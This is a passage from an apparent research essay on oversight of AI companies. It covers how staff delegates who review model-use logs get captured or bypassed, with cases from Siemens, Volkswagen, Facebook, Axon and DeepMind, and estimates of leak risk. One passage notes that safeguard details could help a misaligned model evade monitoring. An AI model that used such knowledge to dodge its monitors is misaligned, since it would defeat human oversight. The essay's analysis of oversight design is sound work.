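BGH (2010), a decision by Germany's Federal Court of Justice, sets out the trial court's findings about Siemens. In 1988 members of the metalworkers' union IG Metall held every employee seat on the company's supervisory board. Senior figures at Siemens, including the board's chairman, began planning to weaken the union through the works councils. Wilhelm Schelsky chaired the works council in Erlangen and led AUB, a rival employees' association. In 1990 he agreed with them to leave Siemens and build up AUB with the company's money.

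Siemens paid Schelsky about €44 million through sham consultancy contracts between 1991 and 2006. The association could not have survived without the money. Siemens also supplied staff for its head office. Schelsky encouraged personnel managers to pick suitable employees and make clear to them that Siemens would favour their candidacy. Where the association won seats on the works council, management reached many agreements with the council that saved the company money or made its plans easier to carry out.

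A works council has extensive legal rights to information, but Siemens did not need to restrict those rights once friendlier people were exercising them. The company's own auditors also failed to stop the payments. They queried them in a routine review at the end of 2005, but the executive who had arranged them got the matter dropped, and Siemens kept paying for most of another year. Gomez and colleagues propose internal auditors as overseers for AI companies, and those auditors would need protection from the same kind of pressure.

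An AI company could influence an election among its staff for much less money, by giving one candidate time to campaign or hinting that serving on the council would help a career. Requiring candidates to declare any help from the company would discourage open favours, but it would not have exposed a scheme like this one, which both sides hid for some 15 years.

### Rewarding them: Volkswagen

Volkswagen's managers concentrated on someone already in office, a works council chairman who had done council work full-time since 1978 and also sat on the supervisory board (BGH 2009). Management consulted the council on decisions well beyond its ordinary remit. In 1993, when Volkswagen seemed certain to dismiss 30,000 workers in Lower Saxony, the council agreed to a four-day week at lower pay to avoid the dismissals.

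The following year the chairman complained that Volkswagen paid its newly recruited managers too much compared with him. The personnel director, whose appointment the chairman had supported, arranged a secret annual bonus for him. The director bypassed the commission that set council members' pay, processed the bonus through the executive payroll office, and did not tell the rest of the management board. Eleven bonuses totalled €1.95 million before tax, and the chairman's income peaked at almost €700,000 in 2002. Volkswagen also paid for private travel and prostitutes, and it paid almost €400,000 on sham invoices in the name of the chairman's lover.

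When two employees questioned the expense claims, the personnel director replaced one of them and told the replacement not to check the claims. In 2004, after an embarrassing incident in a Berlin hotel, he brought back the countersignature requirement he had abolished, and travel costs fell by 85%.

The chairman was sentenced to two years and nine months in prison, but the trial court found that the bonuses had not influenced his work on the councils. If that is right, Volkswagen tried to buy a delegate but did not capture him. The finding is hard to test because the personnel director wanted the chairman's general goodwill and did not tie the money to any particular decision, and nobody can know what disputes a lower-paid chairman might have started.

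The Federal Court upheld the convictions for breach of trust. It struck out those for unlawfully favouring council members, because the two company officers who filed the required complaint had no authority to do so. An AI company that banned favours to delegates would do better to let any employee complain of a breach.

Pay remained a problem at Volkswagen long after the scandal. In January 2023 the Federal Court overturned the acquittals of four former or serving managers whom prosecutors accused of overpaying works council members, according to Conventus Law. German law ties a full-time member's pay to what comparable colleagues earn, but it is hard to know how someone's career would have gone if they had not left their old job decades ago. AI researchers' pay varies widely and often includes shares, so managers would find it even easier to overpay delegates. A company could make this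 harder by setting a pay formula before a delegate takes office and having someone outside management apply it.

### Controlling what they see: Facebook

Delegates who accept no favours can still miss misuse if the company decides what to tell them. In 2020 Facebook (now Meta) gave an outside Oversight Board the power to review its decisions about users' posts. The board reported in October 2021 that it had issued 17 decisions and made more than 75 recommendations. While the board was still choosing cases, its questions also led Facebook to recognise 38 of Facebook's decisions as mistakes. Facebook corrected 35 of them, and in the other three the user had already deleted the post.

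The board could see what Facebook chose to send in answer to its questions. Facebook fully answered 130 of the board's 156 questions about the decisions published by the end of June 2021, partly answered 12, and refused to answer 14. The most serious omission concerned cross-check, a system that gave posts by prominent users special review. When Facebook referred its suspension of Donald Trump to the board, it did not mention cross-check, although it was asking for advice on how to treat political leaders. It mentioned the system only after the board asked whether Trump's account had gone through the ordinary process.

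Even then, Facebook said that cross-check applied to a "small number of decisions", a phrase it later admitted it should not have used. The Wall Street Journal then published details from internal documents that a former employee, Frances Haugen, had copied. Facebook agreed to give the board the ones about cross-check only after the newspaper had reported on them.

Overseers know what they are missing when a company refuses to answer a question, but they cannot ask about a system they have never heard of. A high answer rate is therefore poor evidence that they have seen what matters. At an AI company, delegates who relied on briefings might never learn of a model that only the chief executive's office used. To know what to ask, they would need a complete list of models and users and direct access to the log.

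The Oversight Board judged posts that users could see and complain about, and users sent it about 524,000 cases in its first nine months. Delegates who checked internal model use would get no such help from the public. They would depend on colleagues for tips, and in the Board's case, a former employee acting without permission supplied the information that the official channel had left out.

### Going around them: Axon

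Axon, the American company that makes Tasers and police body cameras, had an AI ethics board of outside experts. The members could see products Axon was still considering and could speak publicly about them. The Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) lists the board's achievements: Axon had kept facial recognition out of its products, withdrawn a tool for collecting social media data, and supported laws to control the use of licence-plate readers.

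The board spent more than a year considering a drone armed with a Taser. In the spring of 2022 it voted 8–4 against even a small pilot, in which police would have used the drone only where they might otherwise have fired a gun. The members knew that Axon might go ahead anyway, so they also set out the controls that a responsible pilot would need.

On 2 June, nine days after a gunman killed 21 people at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced a much larger plan. Axon would place armed drones in schools and other public places and link them to constant camera surveillance. Axon's ethics board had never considered using the drones against mass shootings. "I begged Rick not to go public with the weaponized drone plan," its former chair, Barry Friedman, said in The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023). The board's operating principles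 required Axon to consult it first.

Nine members resigned four days after the announcement. Axon said the same day that it was pausing the project, according to Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*. Smith said he had meant to start a conversation.

Two-thirds of the votes went against Smith, but he announced a bigger version of the project anyway, so he had no need to influence the vote. The members' public resignation had more effect than their advice, but they could resign only once. Axon later bought a maker of military drones, The Markup reported.

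In December 2025 Axon also returned to facial recognition. The Edmonton Police Service's *Police begin Proof of Concept testing of Facial Recognition* (2025) announced a limited trial with Axon's body cameras in Canada. Friedman objected that there had been too little public debate and expert vetting, according to an Associated Press report in the Daily Herald. Smith called the trial "early-stage field research", not a product launch.

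Employees on a review body would have one advantage over Axon's experts. If leaders bypassed them, colleagues who heard about it could refuse to build the product. But these employees would also have more to lose by resigning than Axon's experts, who kept their university posts and other jobs.

### Abolishing the body: DeepMind Health

DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014, launched a health business in February 2016 and appointed a panel of independent reviewers to scrutinise it. In *DeepMind Health Response to Independent Reviewers' Report 2018*, King (2018) presented the panel as an innovation for a technology company. The business's best-known product was Streams, an app that helped British hospital staff spot acute kidney injury.

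Suleyman and King (2017) wrote in *Independent Reviewers release first annual report on DeepMind Health* that the reviewers had "full access to our work". The reviewers met every quarter and published a report each year, which is more openness than Turner's framework offers. The report by the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) covered subjects including clinical usefulness, data governance and security. The reviewers also told DeepMind Health to be more open about how it made money, according to Digital Health's *Deepmind Health should be ‘more transparent about business model’* (2018).

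As far as the reviewers could tell, the health business did not share its data with its parent company, Google. But TechCrunch recalled their warning that the public would find this hard to believe. On 13 November 2018, Hassabis, Suleyman and King (2018) announced in *Scaling Streams with Google* that the Streams team would move to Google.

DeepMind then confirmed that it would scrap the panel, at least in its existing form. It said a body focused on Britain was "unlikely to be the right structure" for an international business, according to Silicon UK's *Google To Take Over Controversial NHS App*. That explanation may have been sincere, but DeepMind ended the reviewers' work just as the app's team was joining Google, and the reviewers had been checking whether the health business kept its data from Google.

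Engadget's *Google reportedly disbands review panel monitoring DeepMind Health AI*, citing a Wall Street Journal report, adds that panel members had questioned how much access to information they had, how much weight their recommendations carried and how independent DeepMind was from Google. The company and its reviewers may therefore have understood "full access" differently.

A reorganisation is a convenient way to end oversight because nobody has to argue against the overseers. Turner's notice rule is partly aimed at such changes. The panel's members were outsiders with other careers, so its closure did them little harm. Employees who lost their delegate posts in a reorganisation might also end up working for a manager whose project they had criticised.

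### Delegates who want power themselves

Some delegates might need no bribe because they already share the leader's aims. A delegate who believed the company had to win a race against a dangerous rival could read about an improper project and approve of it.

Delegates might even take part in a power grab. *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, includes an oversight committee of company leaders and government officials. In one of its two endings, the most advanced AI systems stay under human control, and the few people on the committee gain enormous power over the world's future. The committee both watches the company's models and decides what they do, so there is nobody above it to notice if its members misuse them. The story illustrates this design problem, but it is not evidence that a real committee would end up the same way.

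A body that can only read and report is much less useful to someone trying to seize power. Its members could still do harm, because transcripts might contain material for blackmailing a customer or a politician. An outside record of the files each delegate opens would limit this danger, as well as help enforce the duty to report. The delegates' own use of the models should also appear in the main log, where colleagues or an auditor can check it.

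The rule that any one delegate may raise an alarm protects against fellow delegates as well as executives, provided the alarm goes to someone outside the group. It would not help if all seven delegates were colluding. Even then, layered access gives some protection, since employees who read regular summaries may notice that the delegates have stopped reporting on a project everyone knows exists.

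### The same pressures on a whole staff

Leaders may also be able to undermine universal access by editing the log that everyone reads. To help detect later edits, the company could give an outsider a short digital fingerprint of each day's log, which would no longer match if anyone changed an entry. The fingerprint would not reveal runs that nobody recorded, but an auditor could look for those by comparing the computing power in the log with the total that the data centres supplied.

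Leaders could also hire for loyalty. That would take years in a large company, and it would have to be thorough, because if 99% of 5,000 employees were loyal to the chief executive, 50 would not be. Automation would make it easier by reducing the number of employees. If the company shrank to 200 people, 99% loyalty would leave two who were not loyal.

Money may influence a whole staff more easily than a committee. Many employees of AI companies own shares in their employer, and someone with $2 million in shares would lose $200,000 if a scandal cut the price by 10%. This gives nearly everyone the same reason to keep quiet, so the readers' decisions about reporting are not independent. As in the earlier calculation for 1,000 readers, a higher cost of reporting could cancel the advantage of having more readers. A company could pay seven delegates in cash, or swap their shares for a diversified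 fund, but it could hardly do the same for all staff. Shares were also at stake in 2023, when most of OpenAI's staff backed their dismissed chief executive against the board.

Universal access protects better against threats, since there are too many readers to intimidate, and against abolition, since everyone would notice at once if leaders closed the log. Leaders would have a better chance of avoiding notice if they removed one category of entries at a time, giving a plausible reason for each. Bypassing doesn't arise under universal access, because a log open to all staff gives nobody a right to be consulted.

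### Remedies

The obvious way to keep a chief executive from picking the delegates is to elect them. Siemens secretly backed one side in elections, but that took a lot of money and willing helpers. An executive who appoints the delegates can fill the body with allies for nothing. Leaders can still court the winners of an election, as Volkswagen's managers did. Elected delegates may also share their voters' interests too closely. If a military contract would double the value of everyone's shares, a candidate who promised to scrutinize it might lose.

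Fixed terms do little to prevent capture if leaders can dismiss a delegate early, as Turner's chief scientist could. An outside arbitrator could decide whether a dismissal had good cause. Terms should also be non-renewable, so that a delegate has no reason to please whoever controls reappointment. She might still hope for a promotion afterwards, so the guarantee of her pay and job has to outlast the term.

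Rotation limits how long leaders have to win over each delegate. If a leader has a 10% chance each year of winning over a serving delegate, the chance is 19% after two years and 57% after eight. The chairman of Volkswagen's works council had held the post for four years before the bonuses began, and they continued for ten more. But frequent rotation also means that more delegates are still learning what an ordinary log looks like. Replacing two or three of the seven each year would keep some experienced delegates in place.

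Random selection goes further, since leaders cannot cultivate people before they know who will serve. A body drawn by lot is about as loyal to the leaders as the staff are. If 20% of employees would cover for the chief executive, a random group of seven would have a loyal majority 3.3% of the time. If 70% would, the figure is 87%, but all seven would be loyal only 8% of the time, so letting any one member raise an alarm would still be valuable. The draw has to be verifiable. If delegates need a security clearance or special expertise, whoever decides which employees qualify can shape the result.

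The company would have less control over the delegates if outsiders appointed at least some of them. A court, a university, a union or an independent evaluator could choose them. A government could too, but Forethought counts heads of state among the people who might misuse advanced AI, and a government that buys the company's models has its own reasons to want delegates who stay quiet.

A company would do best to combine these methods, because each can fail in a different way. Suppose the staff elect three delegates, the company draws two by lot, and an outside body appoints two. If leaders have a 20% chance of completely corrupting each method, and the chances are independent, they have a 0.8% chance of controlling all seven delegates, compared with 20% if one executive picks everybody.

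None of these methods would have helped the members of Axon's board, who were honest but could not make the company consult them. A duty to consult needs someone who can enforce it, such as a court that can delay a launch. Keeping a company from abolishing such a board also takes someone outside the company. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has some of this protection, because the company would have to answer to Delaware's attorney general if it took away the committee's power to halt a release.

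## How much does wider access raise the risk of leaks?

Several of the defences against capture let more people see the information. Delegates who rotate out still remember what they read, and outsiders who check the delegates' work learn some of it too. Giving all staff access would add thousands of readers at once. Any of these people might leak information to someone who is not allowed to have it. A company that refuses to open its logs will probably give this risk as its main reason.

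### Estimating the chance of a leak

Suppose N people can read the information, and each has the same small chance p of leaking it in any year, independently of the others. Over t years, the expected number of leaks is p × N × t, and the chance of at least one is approximately 1 − e^(−pNt), where e is about 2.718. While the expected number is well below one, doubling the number of readers roughly doubles the chance of a leak. Once the expected number reaches four or five, a leak is almost certain, so adding readers barely raises the chance.

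The best-known estimate of p comes from Grimes (2016), *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*. He wanted to know whether thousands of people could have kept a secret such as a faked moon landing. He took three real secrets that came out, used generous figures for how many people knew and for how long, and assumed that each secret had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did. From these, he calculated a minimum for p.

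| Secret | People who might have known | Years until exposure | Leaks per million people per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, the US National Security Agency's internet surveillance programme | 30,000 | 6 | 4.1 |
| The Tuskegee study, which left men with syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 4.2 |
| Misleading forensic evidence from the FBI | 500 | 6 | 245 |

Grimes based his main results on the lowest rate, about 4 in a million. At that rate, a company that gave 5,000 employees access for five years would have a 9.5% chance of a leak, compared with about 0.01% if it gave access to seven delegates. At the FBI rate, the chances would be 99.8% and 0.9%.

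### Why the real rate is probably higher

Grimes had to correct his original equation, which gave wrong results when the number of people in on a secret changed. Some of his graphs showed the chance of exposure falling as those people died. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, objected that an exposed conspiracy cannot become secret again. Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, replaced the equation with one that adds up the risk as the number changes. His results for a constant number of people remained valid.

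The correction matters for a company because former employees remember what they read. If 1,000 of the 5,000 employees leave every year and the company replaces them, 10,000 people will have had access by the end of the fifth year. The corrected method then gives a 14% chance of a leak instead of 9.5%.

Grimes also mistakenly uses the chance of at least one leak in a year in place of the expected number of leaks, so his equation can never predict more than one leak a year. This makes almost no difference at a rate of 4 in a million, but it understates the risk at high rates.

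The data are a bigger problem. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, points out that nobody can count the secrets that were kept, so a sample of exposed ones may make leaks look too common. The headcounts bias the estimate the other way. Grimes counted the agency's entire staff for PRISM, while Robbins thinks the number who knew could have been in the hundreds or even the tens. If 300 people knew, the leak rate per person would be 100 times higher, and a group of 5,000 employees would have an 87% chance of a leak within one year.

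Hagen also repeats the philosopher M Dentith's objection that the people who exposed these secrets had not taken part in the wrongdoing. Frederic Whitehurst, for example, reported misconduct in the FBI laboratory that he had only witnessed. This is a serious objection to a theory about conspirators, but it makes the cases more relevant to an AI company, where most readers of an open log would also be bystanders.

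Two of the three institutions were a spy agency and a police laboratory, where, as Robbins notes, secrecy is part of the job and breaking it can have serious consequences. Technology workers mostly risk dismissal or a lawsuit. They also change employers often and have friends at rival companies. For them, a leak rate of 1 in 1,000 per person per year seems more realistic, though it is only a guess. At that rate, the chance of at least one leak within a year would be 99% for 5,000 employees and 0.7% for seven delegates. Grimes's equation would give 63% for the employees, because of its cap.

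### Motive, monitoring and damage

The formula gives every reader the same probability of leaking, p, regardless of what the log contains. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* restates Grimes's model and still treats leaks as independent events. But one shocking entry could give hundreds of employees a reason to leak at the same time.

Employees' reasons for leaking also depend on how the company responds to complaints. Frances Haugen, the former employee who copied Facebook's internal research, had felt that her work on the company's problems was going nowhere, according to a friend quoted in Business Report's *This is how Facebook whistle-blower Frances Haugen took documents from Facebook* (2021). A company that investigates staff complaints may therefore have fewer leaks than an equally open one that ignores them.

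Monitoring should lower p as well. Two US defence officials told Congress that knowing that classified networks are monitored "creates deterrence of willful mischief", though they gave no figures (Federation of American Scientists, 2012). If a newspaper publishes a document that only seven delegates could open, investigators have seven suspects. An open log could record who reads each entry, which might reduce 5,000 suspects to 40. However, leaders could use the same record to find out who had looked at the chief executive's runs, so somebody outside management should keep it.

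The harm from a leak depends on what the leaker could see. If each person is equally likely to leak, 5,000 employees will leak about 700 times as often as seven delegates. Under layered access, though, the employees might see only the number of military contracts, while the delegates read transcripts of military planning. If a leaked transcript does more than 700 times as much harm as a leaked count, most of the expected harm comes from the delegates. A foreign intelligence service would also know which seven people to approach. Delegates therefore need stricter controls than other staff, and perhaps a legal duty of secrecy like the one that binds members of German works councils.

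### The diplomatic cables

The best-documented case of wide access followed by a huge leak comes from the US government. After the September 2001 attacks, American officials concluded that agencies had failed to share what they knew. In 2006 the State Department set up a database of diplomatic cables and connected it to SIPRNet, the Pentagon's network for information classified up to "secret".

Patrick Kennedy, the State Department's head of management, told the Senate's homeland security committee in March 2011 that the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies had asked for the cables and paid for the connection (*Information Sharing in the Era of WikiLeaks*, 2012). The State Department did not think it could decide which soldier needed which cable, so it left that to the agencies that received them. Chelsea Manning, an army intelligence analyst in Iraq, could therefore read cables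 about countries that had nothing to do with her work. She copied more than 250,000 cables and gave them to WikiLeaks, which began publishing them in November 2010.

Nobody seems to have published a reliable figure for how many people had access to Siprnet. The Guardian's *The US embassy cables* (2010) put it in the millions. *Siprnet* (2010), a repost of another Guardian article, says more than three million people held a "secret" clearance or higher in 1993, but far fewer had jobs that let them use the network. A news report republished by Vulners mentions some 220,000 computers.

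If 500,000 people had access, one leak of this size in about four years is 0.5 per million people per year, below even Grimes's lowest rate. Soldiers who face prison may be far more discreet than software engineers. Even so, so many people had access that one of them leaked the material.

The leak was so large because Manning could copy the files without anyone noticing. She is thought to have brought in a music CD, erased it and filled it with documents, according to the Associated Press' *US cuts access to files after leak embarrassment* (2010). Thomas Ferguson, a senior Pentagon official, told senators that the military had knowingly accepted the risk of removable discs in war zones so that information could move quickly. About 40% of its systems in the continental United States had new monitoring software at the time, but it was not available in the war zone. Senator Susan Collins said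 her credit card company could spot unusual charges almost instantly, but the government had missed a quarter of a million downloads in under two months.

The State Department disconnected its database from SIPRNet within days. TIME's *State Pulls the Plug On SIPRNet* described a shift back towards restricting what departments share with each other. The Pentagon blocked about 88% of SIPRNet computers from writing to removable media and required two people to be present at some of the rest.

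The State Department kept sending cables to more than 65 agencies and kept its database open to a more restricted network. *Statement of Ambassador Patrick Kennedy* (2011) also described a possible replacement that resembles layered access. Cleared staff could search an index of subject lines to find out that a cable existed, then request the text through their own agency.

People still disagree about how much harm the leaks did. Hillary Clinton, then secretary of state, said they endangered lives, while Manning's lawyers maintained they did little or no damage, according to MPR News' *State Dept. 'horrified' by WikiLeaks releases* (2013). The American ambassador to Mexico left his post after the Mexican government took offence at his cable criticising its security forces. Robert Gates, then defence secretary, called the leaks embarrassing but did not expect them to complicate foreign policy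 much.

Only part of the State Department's traffic was exposed. The department had put about 250,000 cables on the shared network and sent some 2.4 million by other systems, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Agencies Boost Surveillance of Classified Networks* (2011). The Foreign Service Journal (2011), summarising a Washington Post article, blamed design flaws and user confusion for filling the shared database with material that nobody had meant to share outside the department. An AI company that opened its log could make the same mistake if employees had to mark sensitive entries by hand.

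Closing the database also had a drawback. Senators from both parties warned that agencies would go back to hoarding information. They cited an attempted airliner bombing in 2009, which officials had failed to prevent partly because a warning did not reach the right people in time. An AI company that closed its log after a leak would likewise lose readers who might have spotted misuse.

### Facebook and Google

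Facebook's experience is closer to that of an AI company. Its staff shared research and argued about it on Workplace, an internal version of the social network. According to TIME, Facebook had more than 58,000 employees when Haugen decided in late 2020 to expose it, and many of them could open the documents she later passed on. Her lawyers said she would probably have had access even on another team. She photographed her screen with her phone, which was less likely to arouse suspicion than downloading files, and left with thousands of pages.

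One leak on this scale in a year among 58,000 people is a rate of 17 per million people per year, about four times Grimes's lowest rate. It was far from the only leak at Facebook. SiliconANGLE's *Facebook to impose restrictions on staff talking about politics and social issues* (2020) reported that, after internal arguments had reached the press, Mark Zuckerberg told staff in September 2020 that the company would restrict political discussion at work.

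Facebook responded to Haugen's leak in October 2021 by limiting who could view discussions of subjects including platform safety and elections. According to Fox Business' *Facebook restricts employee access to some internal discussion groups*, the company said that leaks lowered the effectiveness and morale of the teams working on these problems. In an announcement quoted by The Independent, an engineering director said such leaks had increased "in recent months" and complained that outsiders often took them out of context.

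Leaked documents can mislead readers who lack context. A former Facebook employee told Platformer, in *The Facebook Papers' missing piece*, that some internal Workplace posts were much more credible than others, and that outsiders struggled to tell them apart because the leaked copies hid the authors' names and job titles. A leaked usage log would be even easier to misread, since colleagues themselves need to know a user's job to understand an entry. But the documents Frances Haugen leaked also filled a gap in what Facebook had told its own Oversight Board. Facebook's restrictions on internal access protected its safety teams from embarrassment and made it harder for other employees to see what those teams had found.

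Google restricted access to its internal documents for a different reason. Until about 2019, employees could make a document readable by the whole company, then roughly 100,000 people, and anyone there could find it with an internal search engine. According to a Washington Post article reprinted by Business Report, Google tightened access after a wave of employee revolt over alleged sexual misconduct by executives. The article does not mention a leak. Open documents help staff organise as well as leak, and a company that dislikes organised staff can give leaks as its reason for restricting access.

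A company's leaders can easily withdraw access they granted voluntarily, and if they would do so after one leak, staff might not have the log for long. If N employees have access and each leaks at an average rate of p per year, the expected wait for the first leak is 1/(pN) years. With 5,000 employees and a rate of 1 in 1,000 a year, that is about ten weeks. Leaders would do better to agree in advance on a limited response, such as hiding one type of entry for three months while an outsider investigates. Even the State Department and Facebook closed only part of what they had opened after their leaks.

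Apple is an example of a company that started out closed. Most employees know little about what their colleagues are doing, and some keep their own work secret from their spouses. Business Report notes that an Apple employee would be less likely to leave with a collection of documents as large as Haugen's. Such an employee would also have been less likely to find out what Haugen found out.

### Secrecy at AI companies

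AI companies now seem to be somewhere between Facebook's old openness and Apple's secrecy. They limit which staff can see some work, but information still gets out. Buck writes that researchers he knows through AI safety usually tell him only what their employers would approve of, but others occasionally volunteer what look like important trade secrets. He also hears gossip about one company from friends at another. Controls on copying files would not prevent leaks like these.

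OpenAI has shown that a company can keep a secret for a while. Buck says OpenAI hid its o1 model, which was much better than earlier models at some tasks, for ten months before releasing it in September 2024. But Reuters had reported on the work in November 2023 under an early name, Q*. In July 2025 the Financial Times described an OpenAI policy called "information tenting", which limits access to sensitive algorithms and new products. While OpenAI was developing o1, only staff admitted to the project could discuss it in shared offices.

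These restrictions protect research that a rival could copy, so OpenAI may not need equally strict rules for information on how its models are used. But it already withholds information from some of its own employees, and a company with such a system could easily extend it to cover politically awkward uses.

Anything that leaders tell the whole staff may quickly become public. In February 2026, for example, the Wall Street Journal reported what Sam Altman had told OpenAI's employees about the limits he wanted in the company's Pentagon contract. A company that sends every employee a summary of model uses should therefore write it assuming that journalists will read it.

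### Which leaks do harm

Leaks of some kinds of information about model use can be far worse than leaks of others. The table gives a rough judgement of who would be harmed by a leak of each kind and who could reasonably have access to it.

| Content | Who suffers from a leak | How long the harm lasts | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer secrets, such as a law firm's files | The customer and its clients | Often for years | Delegates, when a particular case requires it |
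| Security details, such as what triggers an alarm | Anyone whom the safeguards protect | Until the company changes them | Delegates with the right expertise |
| Plans, such as a shift of computing power to a new project | The company | Until the plan is public | Delegates at once, all staff after a delay |
| Evidence of wrongdoing | Mainly those responsible, though also the company | As long as anyone can act on it | Delegates and an outside body at once, and all staff in a form that hides the other three |

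Charnock and colleagues suggest similar precautions for public disclosure. They would let companies publish some details after a short delay, replace exact computing figures with broad ones and give the rest to trusted outsiders. They also warn that a description of safeguards could help an attacker, or a misaligned model, to evade them. Companies may therefore need to withhold security details from their own models too, because letting AI agents search the open log would show them how the company monitors them.

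Charnock and colleagues concede that summaries cannot remove the risk that regulators or other outsiders will find a company's practices concerning. But they argue that companies benefit from finding such practices before they cause serious incidents. Potential embarrassment should count for little in deciding who may read the log, because almost any evidence of misuse would embarrass the company.

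A document often contains several kinds of content. Haugen's papers included private details about junior employees and Facebook users, which Gizmodo said were too risky to publish. The cables showed that diplomats had been asked to collect foreign leaders' DNA, but they also contained frank assessments that officials had good reason to keep private. If a log stored customers' names, transcripts and security details separately from the basic facts of each run, an employee could expose misuse without also exposing that sensitive material.

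Limiting how much each employee can read would also help. If the limit were 50 entries a working day, one employee would need about 20 years to copy 250,000. Employees can get around a ban on downloads by photographing their screens, but this limit would still restrict how much they could copy. Those who need more than 50 entries to investigate a suspicious pattern could ask a delegate or an outside auditor to raise their limit.

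### The prospect of a leak as a deterrent

Supporters of universal access can argue that some risk of leaks is useful. A leader who expects an improper project to reach the newspapers may never start it. Suppose the project is worth $10 million to him and exposure would cost him $50 million. He should not start it if he thinks the chance of exposure is above 20%.

Even if 5,000 employees can read the log, they can leak evidence of misuse only if they recognise it. Suppose ten of them do. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking it within a year, the chance of a leak is about 1%, which would not deter the person responsible. If the misuse angers them enough to raise each employee's chance to 5%, the chance of a leak is about 40%, which would. Any careless or greedy reader can leak a customer's secret, whether or not they can recognise misuse. Universal access may therefore increase harmful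 leaks more reliably than useful ones.

Timing also limits the deterrent. Hagen, following the philosopher David Coady, notes that many conspiracies need secrecy only until they achieve their aim. If an insider power grab takes a month, the ten angry employees have about a 4% chance of leaking it in time. A leader who succeeds may also control the courts that would have punished him. Even a prompt leak may not stop him if people don't believe it, and Hagen gives several examples of apparent confessions that changed few minds. Employees with access could leak a copy of the log entry, which would be more convincing than a rumour from those who have only heard about a project.

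The evidence for deterrence is thin. Charnock and colleagues cite a 2005 study by Vinten and colleagues, which found that employees tend to do better work when they expect an audit. An expected audit differs from a possible leak because the auditor will certainly look, and will use an official channel. Seven delegates who must report misuse may therefore deter a leader more than thousands of employees with access who might talk to a journalist, provided he cannot control the delegates.

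### Decisions that leave no record

The reply to the deterrence argument is that leaders who fear leaks will stop writing things down. They may phone each other, bring a lawyer into the discussion so they can claim privilege, or enter "strategy support" as the purpose of every run. They could then misuse the models almost as freely as before, and the delegates would have much less evidence to work with.

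Fear of leaks could easily lead employees to discuss sensitive subjects where no lasting record is kept, though no study appears to have measured this at an AI company. Fear of lawsuits had a similar effect at Google. In 2023 a federal judge found that Google had left employees to decide whether to save internal chats during a lawsuit, even though many chats disappeared after 24 hours by default. Some employees had deliberately used these chats for sensitive subjects.

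A model run is harder to hide than a conversation because it uses computing power, and the company's systems can automatically record the account, the model, the time and the amount of computing. Leaders can avoid writing down why a model is being run and on whose instructions, so the parts of the log that explain a run are most likely to deteriorate. Transcripts would still show what the user asked the model to do, unless someone deleted them or ran the model on a separate system.

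A company could protect users' full written explanations by showing them only to the delegates. All staff might still see which department ran a model, how much computing power it used and a broad category of purpose. Users would have less reason to be vague if seven people read their explanations instead of 5,000, although a user with something to hide would still have a reason to lie. The delegates could check a sample of explanations against the transcripts and investigate large runs that lack a proper explanation.

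## Would other employees trust the delegates?

Delegates can read every record honestly and still be of little use if their colleagues don't believe them. Employees learn something from a delegate's assurance that all is well only if the delegate could have found a problem and would have told them about it.

### What a reassurance is worth

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability after new evidence, shows how much a delegate's statement that all is well should count for. Suppose an employee thinks there is a 10% chance that someone is misusing the company's models. If there is misuse, an honest delegate finds it 90% of the time, and she never raises a false alarm. A captured delegate always says that all is well. The employee cannot tell which kind she is listening to, and puts the chance that the delegate is captured at k.

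1. If there is no misuse, both kinds of delegate say that all is well.
2. If there is a misuse, an honest delegate misses it 10% of the time and says that all is well. A captured delegate always says so. The overall chance of a reassurance is r = k + 0.1 × (1 − k).
3. After the reassurance, the chance of misuse is 0.1r ÷ (0.1r + 0.9).

| Chance that the delegate is captured | Chance of misuse after a reassurance |
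|---|---|
| 0% | 1.1% |
| 10% | 2.1% |
| 50% | 5.8% |
| 90% | 9.2% |
| 100% | 10%, as before |

Strictly, k is the chance that the delegate is captured in a company that has misuse to hide. Leaders with nothing to hide have little reason to corrupt anyone. Suppose they capture the delegate 5% of the time when there is no misuse and 90% of the time when there is. Only 13.5% of all delegates are then captured, but a reassurance lowers the chance of misuse only from 10% to 9.2%. An employee could correctly believe that most delegates are honest and still learn almost nothing from their reassurances.

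Secrecy rules can make a delegate's reassurance as unreliable as bribes can. If no delegate is ever captured, but secrecy rules force an honest delegate to give her usual answer in half of all cases of misuse, the chance of misuse after a reassurance is again 5.8%.

Too much trust is also dangerous. Homewood and colleagues warn that an inaccurate compliance review can create a false sense of security, and an inaccurate delegate's report can do the same. An employee who wrongly assumes that capture is impossible will think the risk is 1.1% when it may be 9.2%, and may stop asking questions.

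Colleagues also have to believe the delegates when they raise an alarm. The example above assumes there are no false alarms, but real employees will wonder whether an accuser is mistaken or acting on a grudge. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a chief executive deserves dismissal, and that his overseers dismiss him in 90% of the cases where he does. If they also dismiss him in 10% of the cases where he doesn't, staff who see a dismissal but no evidence should think there is a 50% chance that he deserved it. If they wrongly dismiss him in only 1% of those cases, the chance rises to 91%.

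### OpenAI's board in November 2023

OpenAI's staff had to decide over one weekend whether to trust the company's board, which then had six members. Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever were the company's chief executive, president and chief scientist. Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner came from outside. The board ran the non-profit that controlled the company, and its formal duty was to humanity, so its members were not the employees' delegates. But they could demand information that most employees never saw, and could act on it.

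On 17 November Sutskever and the three outside directors dismissed Altman. They said publicly that he had been "not consistently candid in his communications" with the board and gave no examples. The next day the chief operating officer told staff that the decision had nothing to do with malfeasance or with the company's safety, security or financial practices.

The directors knew much more than they told staff. Sutskever testified in a 2025 deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that he had sent the outside directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying and setting executives against one another. Much of its evidence was screenshots from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Toner said in a 2024 podcast interview that Altman had repeatedly misinformed the board about the company's safety processes, and that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from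 Twitter. The directors had told almost nobody about their plan because they expected Altman to obstruct it. Altman has said he disagrees with Toner's recollection.

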